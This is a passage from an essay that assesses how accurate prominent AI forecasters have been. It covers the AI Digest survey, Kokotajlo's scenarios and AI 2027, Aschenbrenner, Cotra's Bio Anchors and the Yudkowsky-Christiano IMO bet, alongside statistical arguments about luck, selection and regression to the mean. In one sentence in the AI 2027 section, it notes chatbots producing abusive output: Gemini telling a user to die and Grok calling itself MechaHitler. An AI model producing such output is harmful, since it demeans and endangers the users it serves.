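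The respondents also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its ratings of its own models' risk in three areas during the year. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The forecasts' Brier score is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% each time would have scored. Three questions are too few to show that the respondents forecast risk badly, and a company's rating of its own product is an imperfect measure of danger, but there is no sign here of the skill the same people had on benchmarks. Epoch AI found that they had doubted models would soon give people without expertise real help with weapons.

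Survey respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts as those who expected them later. The later group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. The earlier group made bolder benchmark forecasts, but these were no more accurate on the whole. If expecting human-level machines soon reflected a better understanding of AI, the earlier group should have forecast more accurately than the later one.

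Epoch AI's discussion suggests this may be because a person can expect benchmark scores to climb quickly and still think human-level AI is decades away, since the benchmarks leave out much of what workers do. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has publicly argued for timelines of several decades, while Lifland had a median of around 2031 when the two compared views. They disagree more about what benchmark scores mean than about what next year's scores will be. A year of benchmark results can do little to settle this kind of disagreement, just as it could do little to separate view A from view C in the previous section.

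This counts against a simple version of the first premise, but it does not show that the well-known forecasters are no better than anyone else. The whole group was unusually hopeful about AI progress, so the survey compared more enthusiastic forecasters with somewhat less enthusiastic ones. Some of the best-known forecasters also did very well. AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027, reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that, among its staff who forecast under their own names, Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. All three lost the most ground on a benchmark where they had overestimated progress.

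### The forecasts of 2026

AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. The questions resolve at the end of the year, so there are no final scores yet. The Forecasting Research Institute has set up a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, who answer new questions every month or so.

A question with a distant deadline can make forecasters look fairly accurate even if they expected progress to be much slower than it was. In August and September 2025, the panel's organisers asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carried a $1 million prize. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that their median was 60% by 2040. A 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16 whether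 the event happens in the first year or the last. But if the chance is the same each year, 60% by 2040 implies only about 6% for the first year.

The panel also answered a question with a shorter deadline, in a survey that opened on 20 April 2026. It concerned the longest software task that an AI system can complete 80% of the time, which the research organisation METR measures by how long a human expert would need. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's forecast for December and covered most of the increase that the other two groups had predicted.

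The same survey hints that the old difference between the groups is disappearing. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster expects AI to manage eight-hour tasks at that success rate by 2028, while the median expert expects it by 2030. In 2022, the superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts. The panels are not quite comparable, since the new one counts economists and policy researchers among its experts, but we can no longer assume that specialists expect faster progress.

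Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compiled forecasts covering the previous eighteen months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts by less. The main exception was the leaders of AI companies, who had been slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that expecting their six-month predictions to take between six and eighteen months would have worked pretty well. His ranking deserves less weight than the tournament's because he chose which forecasts to grade and had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. Still, he also graded his own forecasts and found that they had underestimated progress.

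Cotra also underestimated AI progress this year. In January 2026, the best model could complete tasks of about five hours with a 50% success rate. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours for the end of the year, but she predicted 24 because progress seemed to have sped up. A month later, she explained why that was too low in a post titled *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

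## The forecasters best known for being right

Kokotajlo did well in the AI Digest survey, placing 41st out of 413, but his reputation comes from a story about the near future that he posted in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote of the story, "He got it all right," then immediately added "Okay, not literally all" and listed some errors. Alexander was by then a volunteer on Kokotajlo's next project. A few records like this one account for most of the trust people place in the forecasters, so it matters how good those records are when the misses are included.

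### Kokotajlo's story of 2022 to 2026

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) imagined each year from 2022 to 2026 in turn, taking the years he had already imagined as given. He expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from his scenario. The best-known language model at the time was GPT-3, which could continue a piece of text but couldn't hold a conversation.

He predicted that in 2022 companies would turn their models into chatbots that people found fun but intellectuals found shallow. In 2023 the hype would be "insane", and revenue would be high enough to pay back training costs of hundreds of millions of dollars within a year or so. In 2024 the largest training run would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the United States and China would be using tariffs and export controls to fight over chips. By 2025 nobody would be excited about making models bigger. Developers would instead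 run them for longer before they answered, in "bureaucracies" where several copies of a model divide the work. In 2026 AI assistants would finally be useful for serious work, but they would not yet speed up world economic growth.

The claim about 2025 is the most impressive. It describes today's reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and the agent systems that companies build from them. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had kept asking what the obvious next step would be for existing technology. He said he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years". He also took his estimates of falling computing costs largely from Cotra, and anyone could see in 2021 that developers were making their models much bigger every year.

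His worst miss was about politics. He expected AI-written propaganda and censorship to become so effective that by 2026 the internet would have split into separate ideological territories, including a conservative Christian one with its own email, social network and payment system. He now says he "basically missed this", though he isn't sure how much hidden influence AI has had. He also expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse. He thought models would learn to act as agents by playing games such as Diplomacy, but developers trained them on coding, mathematics and web research instead. An AI called Cicero played Diplomacy at a human level in 2022, three years earlier than he predicted, although the other players didn't know it was a machine.

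*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) comes closest to an independent grading of the forecast. The grader pulled out every meaningful claim about 2022 to 2024 and marked them all in about an hour, mostly by intuition.

| Verdict | Claims about 2022 | Claims about 2023 | Claims about 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly right or unclear | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
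| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Number of claims | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

(The totals in the post's bottom row include an 8 and a 6, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7, as a commenter noticed.) Kokotajlo was completely right on 54% of the claims. The share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect from a story in which each year builds on the last. The grader also rated how hard each claim had been to foresee, from 1 (generally known) to 5 (no trend behind it), which was sensible because the list includes claims as easy as "the hype is building".

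Different graders would produce different totals. One grader considered Kokotajlo's claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models one of his most impressive. Collier counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models that year. Collier also credited Kokotajlo with foreseeing the chip war, but Alexander counted that forecast as an error, since the chip war began in late 2022, not 2024.

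In 2021 Kokotajlo challenged anyone who later held the story's errors against him to produce an equally detailed one they had written that year. The challenge is fair, but without a rival story his admirers can't say how much better he did than a well-informed person who tried the same exercise, because a Bayes factor compares two views. Still, his record is very good. I remember what most people thought of chatbots in 2021, but few of them wrote it down.

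### AI 2027 and its pace of progress

The promised sequel, AI 2027, came out in April 2025, after Kokotajlo had joined and left OpenAI. It follows a fictional company whose coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research, leading to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, by about the end of that year. Its authors included numbers so that people could check their predictions, and they did the first check themselves in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

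| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

To combine such different quantities, the forecasters convert each one into a pace, where 1 means reality is keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. The valuation shows roughly how this works. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April. A company in the scenario took about two months to reach $500 billion, and OpenAI took about six, so the pace was about 2/6, or a third.

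The overall result depends heavily on how they average the paces. Seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The authors averaged first within each category and then across the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%, and they reported roughly 65%. Averaging the individual predictions instead would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose all seven predictions about computing have a pace of 1, and the other eight, two in each of four categories, have a pace of 0.5. Then

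average over categories = (1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.60

average over predictions = (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) / 15 ≈ 0.73.

The authors had good reason to prefer the lower figure, because their forecast depends less on computing power than on what AI can do with it. The lower figure also made them look worse, so choosing it is some evidence of honesty.

The pace can be turned back into a date:

real date = start + (scenario date − start) / pace.

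January 2027 is 21 months after April 2025. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, those 21 months of progress would take about 32 months, so the events the scenario put at the start of 2027 would happen around the end of that year, and those it put at the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029. The forecasters expect growth in computing and staff to slow, so they moved both dates at least another half-year later.

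Forecasters who grade their own predictions can be generous to themselves. AI 2027 included a graph of how long a coding task AI would be able to complete, and the graph contained an error. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as the published graph predicted, but 1.04 times as fast as in a corrected version. The forecasters reported both figures, but the first should count because readers saw the published graph. AI 2027 also predicted that by late 2025 there would no longer be incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. Then xAI's chatbot Grok started calling itself MechaHitler. The forecasters call this a "potential counterexample", since users had partly provoked it.

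Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the scenario again in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and put the pace at 70–90%. Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. Between the two gradings they removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the bad miss on SWE-bench, and the late-2025 predictions about computing. They also replaced their single estimate of how much AI speeds up research with two. Because of these changes, the rise from 65% to 75% is not a measured acceleration.

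According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the scenario's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was "very on-point", but the next section was less accurate. The Chinese government does not seem to have merged the country's AI projects and given them priority for computing power by the middle of the year, as the scenario predicted. The biggest numerical error was in the forecast of how much the public would care about AI. The survey the authors had chosen showed no increase, and they now wonder whether they chose the wrong one. They may have, but a forecaster can offer that explanation for almost any miss.

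An independent tracker follows 53 of the scenario's predictions, with AI agents gathering the evidence and a person approving each change. In 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. The first three groups make up 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%, but 87% of the 31 that remain if we leave out the emerging and untestable ones. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on how many of the 13 emerging predictions come true. The tracker's owner noticed that predictions about security were coming true earlier than predictions about ability. For example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before the scenario's AI did.

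A pace below 1 doesn't really count against these authors. Alexander wrote at publication that Kokotajlo's own median for the explosive phase had already moved to 2028, that other team members had later dates, and that readers might think of the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. If they believed that, they should have expected progress to be slower than the scenario, and it was. But most people who have heard of AI 2027 remember the year in the title, which the authors kept partly because changing it would have been annoying.

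Their forecasts have since moved in both directions. They predict when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, with Lifland giving a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2070. The three work together and have seen the same evidence but still disagree, so there is no single AI 2027 forecast to believe. They now make all their forecasts on the assumption that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, which will make the forecasts harder to prove wrong if governments or companies slow it down.

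### Aschenbrenner's essay and its two scorecards

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, shortly after leaving OpenAI. By then GPT-4 was over a year old and companies were already building enormous data centres, so he had much more evidence than Kokotajlo had in 2021. He wrote that models would outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026, and that it was "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 they could do the work of an AI researcher. He expected effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently developers use it, to grow about tenfold a year. He also predicted that openly released models would fall behind as American companies guarded their methods, and that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would set up its own project to build advanced AI.

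Two people published scorecards of the essay in 2026. In March, Harris graded the whole essay theme by theme. In June, two years after the essay came out, another grader marked eight major predictions and judged three to be on track: investment, the growth of effective compute, and the comparison with college graduates. The grader counted one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge.

Harris and the June grader disagree about the forecaster's clearest mistake. Harris chose the revenue forecast, which was much too high. The June grader mentioned that revenue was behind but did not include it among the eight verdicts. The only prediction the grader marked wrong was the one about open models, because the best Chinese ones were just three to six months behind the leading American systems and far cheaper.

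I think the June grader's choice matters more. Much of the essay is an argument for locking down the laboratories so that rivals cannot copy American AI, and that argument is much weaker if rivals can build something similar within months. If Aschenbrenner meant only that the very best models would be proprietary, he was right, because they still are. The grader admitted this but explained that the essay's policy advice depends on the stronger claim.

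The two scorecards aren't very independent of each other, since both graders used Claude for the research. Harris's scorecard also changed in response to readers. One complained that missing the revenue figure by less than a factor of two wasn't so bad, and Harris softened the wording. Another pointed out that the scorecard covered too little of the race between the United States and China, which is central to the essay, and Harris added a section on it. The changes were reasonable, but they show how much a grade can depend on who happens to comment.

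### Cotra's good method and late date

Cotra's third place in the AI Digest survey is one of the best results by any well-known forecaster on a shared set of questions. Her most influential forecast, a 2020 report known as Bio Anchors, did less well. In it she estimated when AI would match human abilities across the board. She worked out how fast effective compute was growing, and guessed how much such an AI would need by comparing it with biological quantities, such as the computation done by a human brain. Her median date was in the 2050s.

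Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, gives Ajeya Cotra a lot of credit. She expected progress to come from huge increases in computing power, and it did. She was close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper. Her mistake was in one number, how quickly researchers would find more efficient methods. She assumed efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, and the later estimate is about 200%.

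The two kinds of growth multiply, so the error compounds. Between 2020 and 2025, available computing grew about 3.6-fold a year and efficiency about threefold, for a total of about 10.7. Cotra's assumptions gave a total of only about 3.6. Over five years,

Cotra's rate: 3.6⁵ ≈ 600

actual rate: 10.7⁵ ≈ 140,000

which is a difference of more than 200 times. Alexander describes the distance to human-level AI in her model as about twelve factors of ten. At a constant 3.6 a year, that would take about 22 years, and at 10.7 it would take about 12. Aschenbrenner's tenfold growth was nearly exactly right, but he was writing four years later and had much better data.

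Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research" on this number and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on one study of six image-recognition systems, in which the computing needed for a fixed result halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than that because she thought narrow, well-defined tasks might be easier to improve on. Later research suggested the opposite, that progress is faster on hard tasks because researchers haven't yet found the easy improvements.

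A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested instead that social pressure may have more or less fixed Cotra's answer in advance, and that if she had used a higher number for efficiency, she would have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. The commenter pointed out that when she moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she gave about five reasons, and none was simply that efficiency was improving faster. Alexander replied that only one suitable study existed in 2020, which left her little room to choose, and that rounding its figure the other way would still have produced a date that was too late. I think Alexander's argument is stronger, though it's nearly impossible to rule out the commenter's theory for any forecast.

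It's also slightly premature to call Cotra's original date wrong, since the 2050s are still ahead and no AI yet indisputably meets her definition. But nearly everyone who works on the question, including Cotra, now expects such AI much earlier. Her report gave it less than a 10% chance of arriving by the date that is now the typical forecast.

Yudkowsky had criticised Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors for forecasting progress that was too slow, and he was right about the direction of the error. But he expected some new kind of AI to make her calculations irrelevant, and so far the existing kind has instead improved faster than she thought. The blogger Nostalgebraist got closer to the problem. He argued that the elaborate model depended on one or two uncertain numbers, and mentioned the efficiency estimate almost as an aside.

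Cotra's more recent forecasts are short-term and easier to score. In January 2026 she listed ten things AI might do by December, giving five about an 80% chance and five about 20%. She graded them in August, with help from two AI models, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Two had clearly happened, both from the 80% group. AI had finished a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old, and several systems had got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI had probably made a simple visual novel from a one-paragraph prompt, but it had not organised a wedding. She had given it about a 20% chance of writing a paper for a top mathematics or computer science journal, and she judged that it had done this "in spirit" because it had proved results of that standard.

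She concluded that things were happening 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities add up to 5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 5 events for the year, or about 3 by mid-August if they were spread evenly. Her conclusion depends on two doubtful cases, because counting them gives four events, a third more than expected, and leaving them out gives only two. It may also be right about mathematics but not about everything else on the list.

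### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano spent a long time looking for a disagreement that would be settled before AI had transformed the world, and they found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano set out the terms early the next year in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky 16%, that an AI would win gold by 2025 under roughly the same time limits as the human contestants. They bet reputation rather than money.

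Christiano measured the stakes in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit,

and if none did, Christiano would gain

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits,

or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano accepted that he had lost after AI systems from Google and OpenAI reached the gold standard. With a Bayes factor of 2, someone who had trusted both men equally would now give Yudkowsky's view 67%. Someone who had trusted Christiano three times as much would go from 25% to 40% for Yudkowsky, and so would still prefer Christiano.

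Even doubling Yudkowsky's weight is too much. A commenter objected that the odds should move by a factor of more like 1.05, because neither man had thought about the question for long. Christiano largely agreed and moved his remark about the doubling into a footnote. A quick guess about a mathematics contest isn't a very good measure of whose general picture of AI is better, which is what listeners want to know.

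We can put rough numbers on the objection. Suppose there is only a 25% chance that the two forecasts followed from the men's general views, and a 75% chance that they were just guesses, in which case both views really implied about 12%. Then

P(gold given Yudkowsky's view) = 0.25 × 0.16 + 0.75 × 0.12 = 0.13

P(gold given Christiano's view) = 0.25 × 0.08 + 0.75 × 0.12 = 0.11.

The Bayes factor is 0.13/0.11, or about 1.2, so the listener who began undecided ends up at 54%. I made up the 25%, but I'd be surprised if a careful person ended up much above 60% from this event alone.

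The medal also involved some luck. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that the AI systems solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and that those five were unusually easy for the contest. No AI solved the sixth, which was extremely hard. A typical year would have had two hard problems, and the same systems might have missed gold. Christiano had worried about this in 2022. He would have preferred to bet on the hardest problem, which he gave AI only a 4% chance of solving, but Yudkowsky never gave a probability for it.

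Another commenter on Christiano's post gave 30% for gold and, when asked why, said it was "just an intuition". By the same arithmetic, that commenter beat Yudkowsky by a factor of 0.30/0.16, or about 1.9, nearly as much as Yudkowsky beat Christiano by, but nobody has proposed deferring to the commenter about the future of humanity.

### Bold forecasts that failed

Other people who expected rapid progress made forecasts that turned out wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years have passed, and hospitals still train and hire radiologists. Hinton has since said he was thinking only about reading scans and was wrong about the timing. But reading scans is only part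 of a radiologist's job, and any hospital that had followed his advice would have run short of doctors.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. By that autumn AI was writing most of the code for some teams, including many at Anthropic, but people still wrote far more than a tenth of the world's code. Amodei hadn't said whose code he meant, but his forecast was wrong if he meant everyone's, as most listeners assumed.

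Hinton and Amodei know far more about AI than most people who forecast it. They were right that AI would get much better at reading images and writing code, but wrong about how quickly it would take over that work, which depends on hospitals, employers and software teams as well as on the models. In the interview with Collier, Kokotajlo said Amodei had been "too bullish" in expecting human-level AI by now. He added that such people were clearly outnumbered by those who had dismissed the idea as science fiction. That's probably true, but he didn't count either group, and a fair comparison would need dated claims from both.

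### An ordinary hit rate

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, gives some idea of how often modest forecasts by well-informed people come true. It makes about ten predictions each year for the following twelve months and grades them in the next edition. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones. On the same basis, Kokotajlo's story scores 54%, or 67% with half credit.

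So Kokotajlo did somewhat better, while looking up to three years ahead instead of one. But the two lists are very different. The State of AI Report predicts specific and fairly unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover, and points out that it could score higher by predicting that nothing unusual will happen. Kokotajlo wrote a continuous story that mixed plenty of safe claims with the daring ones. Also, no one outside the State of AI Report graded its predictions, although it publishes a reason for each verdict.

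They have often been right too early. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an open part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked it as a miss in 2019, three years before chips became central to the export controls. Counting half credits, they scored 75% on what AI companies would do, 63% on research, 44% on hardware, and 38% each on geopolitics and investment, which had only four questions apiece. Kokotajlo's record is similar, with his best predictions about how developers would use language models and his worst about chip factories and politics.

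## Luck, selection after the fact and influence as explanations of success

About half of the State of AI Report's predictions come true, and Kokotajlo did somewhat better. Insight could explain the difference, but so could luck, since most people looked closely at his 2021 story only after much of it had come true. The second premise of the argument is that insight explains the forecasters' success better than luck, selection or influence does. An invented case where we know who is skilled is the easiest way to see how much luck and selection can explain.

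### A thousand forecasters

Suppose 1,000 people each make ten yes-or-no predictions, and a guesser has an even chance of getting each one right. Ten of the people, or 1%, are skilled and are right 80% of the time. The other 990 are guessing. The expected numbers of perfect records are

guessers: 990 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

skilled forecasters: 10 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 1.07.

About two people therefore get all ten right. If a newspaper reports on one of them, the chance that the person is skilled is 1.07/2.04, or about 53%.

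The Bayes factor gives the same answer and also works for records that include wrong calls. Each correct call is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as likely from a skilled person as from a guesser, and each wrong call is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times as likely. Before any calls are counted, the odds that a person is skilled are 1 to 99.

| Record | Bayes factor | Chance of skill |
|---|---|---|
| 5 right, 0 wrong | 10.5 | 10% |
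| 10 right, 0 wrong | 110 | 53% |
| 10 right, 2 wrong | 17.6 | 15% |
| 16 right, 4 wrong | 47 | 32% |
| 20 right, 0 wrong | 12,100 | 99% |

One wrong forecast cancels out about two correct ones. If a forecaster's admirers remember ten correct forecasts and forget two wrong ones, they will estimate a 53% chance that the forecaster is skilled, when the estimate should be 15%.

Longer records help, but slowly. Even a skilled person has only about a 1% chance of getting twenty out of twenty. The typical skilled person gets sixteen, and after that record the odds are still about two to one against skill. Outside this simple example, more testing can even make things worse. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens describe a model in which each result is skill plus noise. As selection is repeated, the average skill of the survivors rises at first but can eventually fall.

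The ten predictions may also be linked. In the extreme case, they all depend on whether AI progress is fast, so everyone gets all ten right or all ten wrong. About 495 guessers and 8 skilled people would then have perfect records, and the chance that a given one of them is skilled would be 1.6%. If the ten predictions amount to five independent ones, the chance is 10%. Real AI forecasts are somewhere in between, but benchmark scores tend to rise together, so a year of correct benchmark forecasts is probably closer to the extreme case.

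A larger pool doesn't by itself make a perfect record less likely to reflect skill. If 10,000 people took part and 1% were skilled, about twenty would have perfect records, each still with a 53% chance of reflecting skill. But if the 9,000 newcomers were all guessers, about ten guessers and one skilled person would have perfect records, and the chance would drop to 10%. Something like this may have happened after ChatGPT came out, when many people started making predictions about AI. It is less of a concern for predictions from 2015 or 2021, when few people were making them.

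Finding a perfect record is also weak evidence that skilled forecasters exist. If all 1,000 people were guessing, there would be a 62% chance of at least one perfect record. If ten of them were skilled, the chance would be 88%, so finding a perfect record gives a Bayes factor of only 1.4.

All of these results depend on the assumption that 1% of the people are skilled. If 10% were, a perfect record would give a 92% chance of skill. Tetlock's superforecasters show that some people are better at predicting events, mostly geopolitical ones with near deadlines. The 1% may therefore be too low, but nobody knows the right figure for AI.

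### Regression to the mean

People who do extremely well usually do less well next time, because part of their result was luck and the luck doesn't repeat. If skill varies smoothly from person to person, the best estimate of someone's next score is roughly

expected next score = group average + r × (last score − group average)

r = variance of skill / (variance of skill + variance of luck).

The listener should expect the same score again if luck plays no part (r = 1), and the group average from everybody if results are all luck (r = 0).

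Suppose forecasters are right 55% of the time on average, and their true ability has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which is a variance of 0.01. Over ten roughly even calls, the variance from luck is about 0.25/10 = 0.025, so r, the share of total variance that comes from ability, is 0.01/0.035, or 0.29. A forecaster who got ten out of ten therefore has an expected accuracy of about 55 + 0.29 × 45 = 68% on future calls. Over a hundred calls, the variance from luck falls to 0.0025 and r rises to 0.8. A forecaster who got 90 out of 100 then has an expected accuracy of 83%, which makes this a much better record than ten out of ten, even though a perfect score looks more impressive.

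Kokotajlo's second scenario, AI 2027, did less well than his first, as we would expect from regression to the mean. But two scenarios can't show much, and he and his co-authors had said that AI 2027 depicted faster progress than they expected. Likewise, if a critic's predictions have been terrible, some of that was probably bad luck, and the next ones should be less terrible.

### Economists who called the extremes

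Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of bad judgement. They derived this from a formal model and tested it in two laboratory experiments and on professional economists' forecasts for the Wall Street Journal. The Journal data covered three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*.

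*“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) describes an economist who correctly predicted six unusual events, more than any other forecaster, but had the worst overall record. That economist's forecasts were off by 41.5%, while the others' were off by 17.4% on average. Sung Won Sohn had the most accurate forecast in the last period because he predicted high inflation when most of his colleagues expected it to be low. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker who could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the previous two periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

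Fang's explanation, in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, is that people who overreact to signals make more extreme forecasts. A small example shows how much this can help them. Suppose inflation varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1, and every quarter two forecasters receive the same signal, which is the true figure plus a random error with the same standard deviation. The best forecast is half the signal, which is what a careful forecaster announces, but an overreactor announces the whole signal. Anything more than two standard deviations above average counts as extreme.

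| | Careful forecaster | Overreactor |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Extreme forecasts per 1,000 quarters | 2.3 | 79 |
| Extreme forecasts that came true | 1.4 | 14 |

The overreactor correctly calls ten times as many extreme events, so a prize for foreseeing big surprises would almost certainly go to that person. But the careful forecaster's average squared error is half as large, and about 61% of the careful forecaster's rare extreme predictions come true, compared with 18% of the overreactor's.

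Denrell goes further, claiming that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all". That seems too strong, because in the example a bold forecast from the careful person is worth hearing. The listener needs to know how many of the forecaster's other bold predictions failed. The sample was also short. A commenter at Daily Speculations, a blog about markets, complained that the data ran only from mid-2002 to mid-2005 and asked why Denrell and Fang had not used more. The model and the experiments provide some support, but three years of one newspaper's forecasts are weak evidence for a general law about experts.

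Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, showed that the problem arises even when nobody is overreacting. They simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared the best possible forecast with an "extremist" one that added 2.5 to it every time. The average error was 0.64 for the best forecast and 2.51 for the extremist. Among only the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist had the lower average error, 1.16 compared with 1.35. A judge who starts from extreme events and looks up who predicted them will therefore favor extremists. Lerch and colleagues advise sorting by forecast instead of by outcome, so a fair judge would collect all the occasions on which someone predicted something extreme and count how often it happened.

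### Long runs of success

Denrell and Chengwei Liu (2012) studied repeated success by simulating five million players in a game of 50 rounds, according to the health news site The Doctor Will See You Now. Each player had a level of skill and a level of dependence, which determined how much the result of one round affected the next. Average skill was highest among players with about 40 wins and fell after that, so the players who won all 50 rounds were not the most skilled.

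It is easy to see why with a simple version of such a game:

chance of winning = w × (last result) + (1 − w) × skill,

where the last result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and w is the player's dependence. A mediocre player with skill 0.5 and w = 0.9 has a 95% chance of winning again after a win. If the first round depends only on skill, the chance of winning all fifty is 0.5 × 0.95⁴⁹, or about 4%. An excellent player with skill 0.9 and no dependence has a chance of 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. So a perfect run is eight times as likely from the mediocre player, who is just as likely to lose all fifty.

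*A normative theory of luck* (2023) describes a similar pattern in pop music, drawn from Liu's analysis of 8,297 acts on the American singles chart between 1980 and 2008. After an act reached the top 20, its next single peaked between 40th and 45th on average. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best prospects, presumably because fewer of them owed their position to a song that happened to go viral.

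These results apply when performance depends on strong "rich-get-richer" processes, which make sustained success a worse sign of skill, as Denrell explains in *Top Performance and Strategic Opportunities*. If each round of a game is independent, however, the player with 50 wins is the best bet.

### Do AI forecasters fit the pattern?

Denrell and Fang's result applies best to people famous for one or two bold predictions, and much less to people with fully scored records. Cotra came third in a survey that counted all her answers, including the bad ones, so she could not have been picked out for her extreme predictions alone. Her mistakes also go in both directions, unlike those of someone who simply exaggerated everything. The result applies more to Yudkowsky, because much of his reputation rests on a few bold positions and he has published few scored forecasts.

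Inflation also goes up and down, so an economist who predicts extreme inflation every quarter will soon look foolish. AI capabilities have mostly gone up, and anyone who said each year that progress would be faster than people thought has usually been right since 2020, at least on benchmarks. That person might have said the same about any technology. The experts who forecast green hydrogen and carbon capture in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were optimistic too, and those technologies fell short of their forecasts.

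The long boom therefore has the same effect as dependence in Denrell and Liu's game. If fast progress in one year makes fast progress in the next more likely, an optimist who happens to be right in 2021 will probably be right in 2022 and 2023 too, with no additional insight. The best evidence of skill would be also having correctly predicted where AI would be slow. By that standard, a mixed record that includes some correct doubts may be more impressive than an unbroken run of correct optimistic forecasts.

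Success can also bring better information. A forecaster who becomes well known gets to talk to people inside the AI companies, which improves the next forecast. Early success therefore makes later success more likely, but this should not bother a listener much, because forecasts that are accurate thanks to good contacts are still accurate for as long as the contacts last.

### Hindsight and the doubters who never published

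Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know how something turned out to overestimate how predictable it was. Outcome bias, a related error, is judging a decision by its result instead of by the reasoning behind it. *A normative theory of luck* cites classic experiments on both. Lerch and colleagues mention the trial that followed the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

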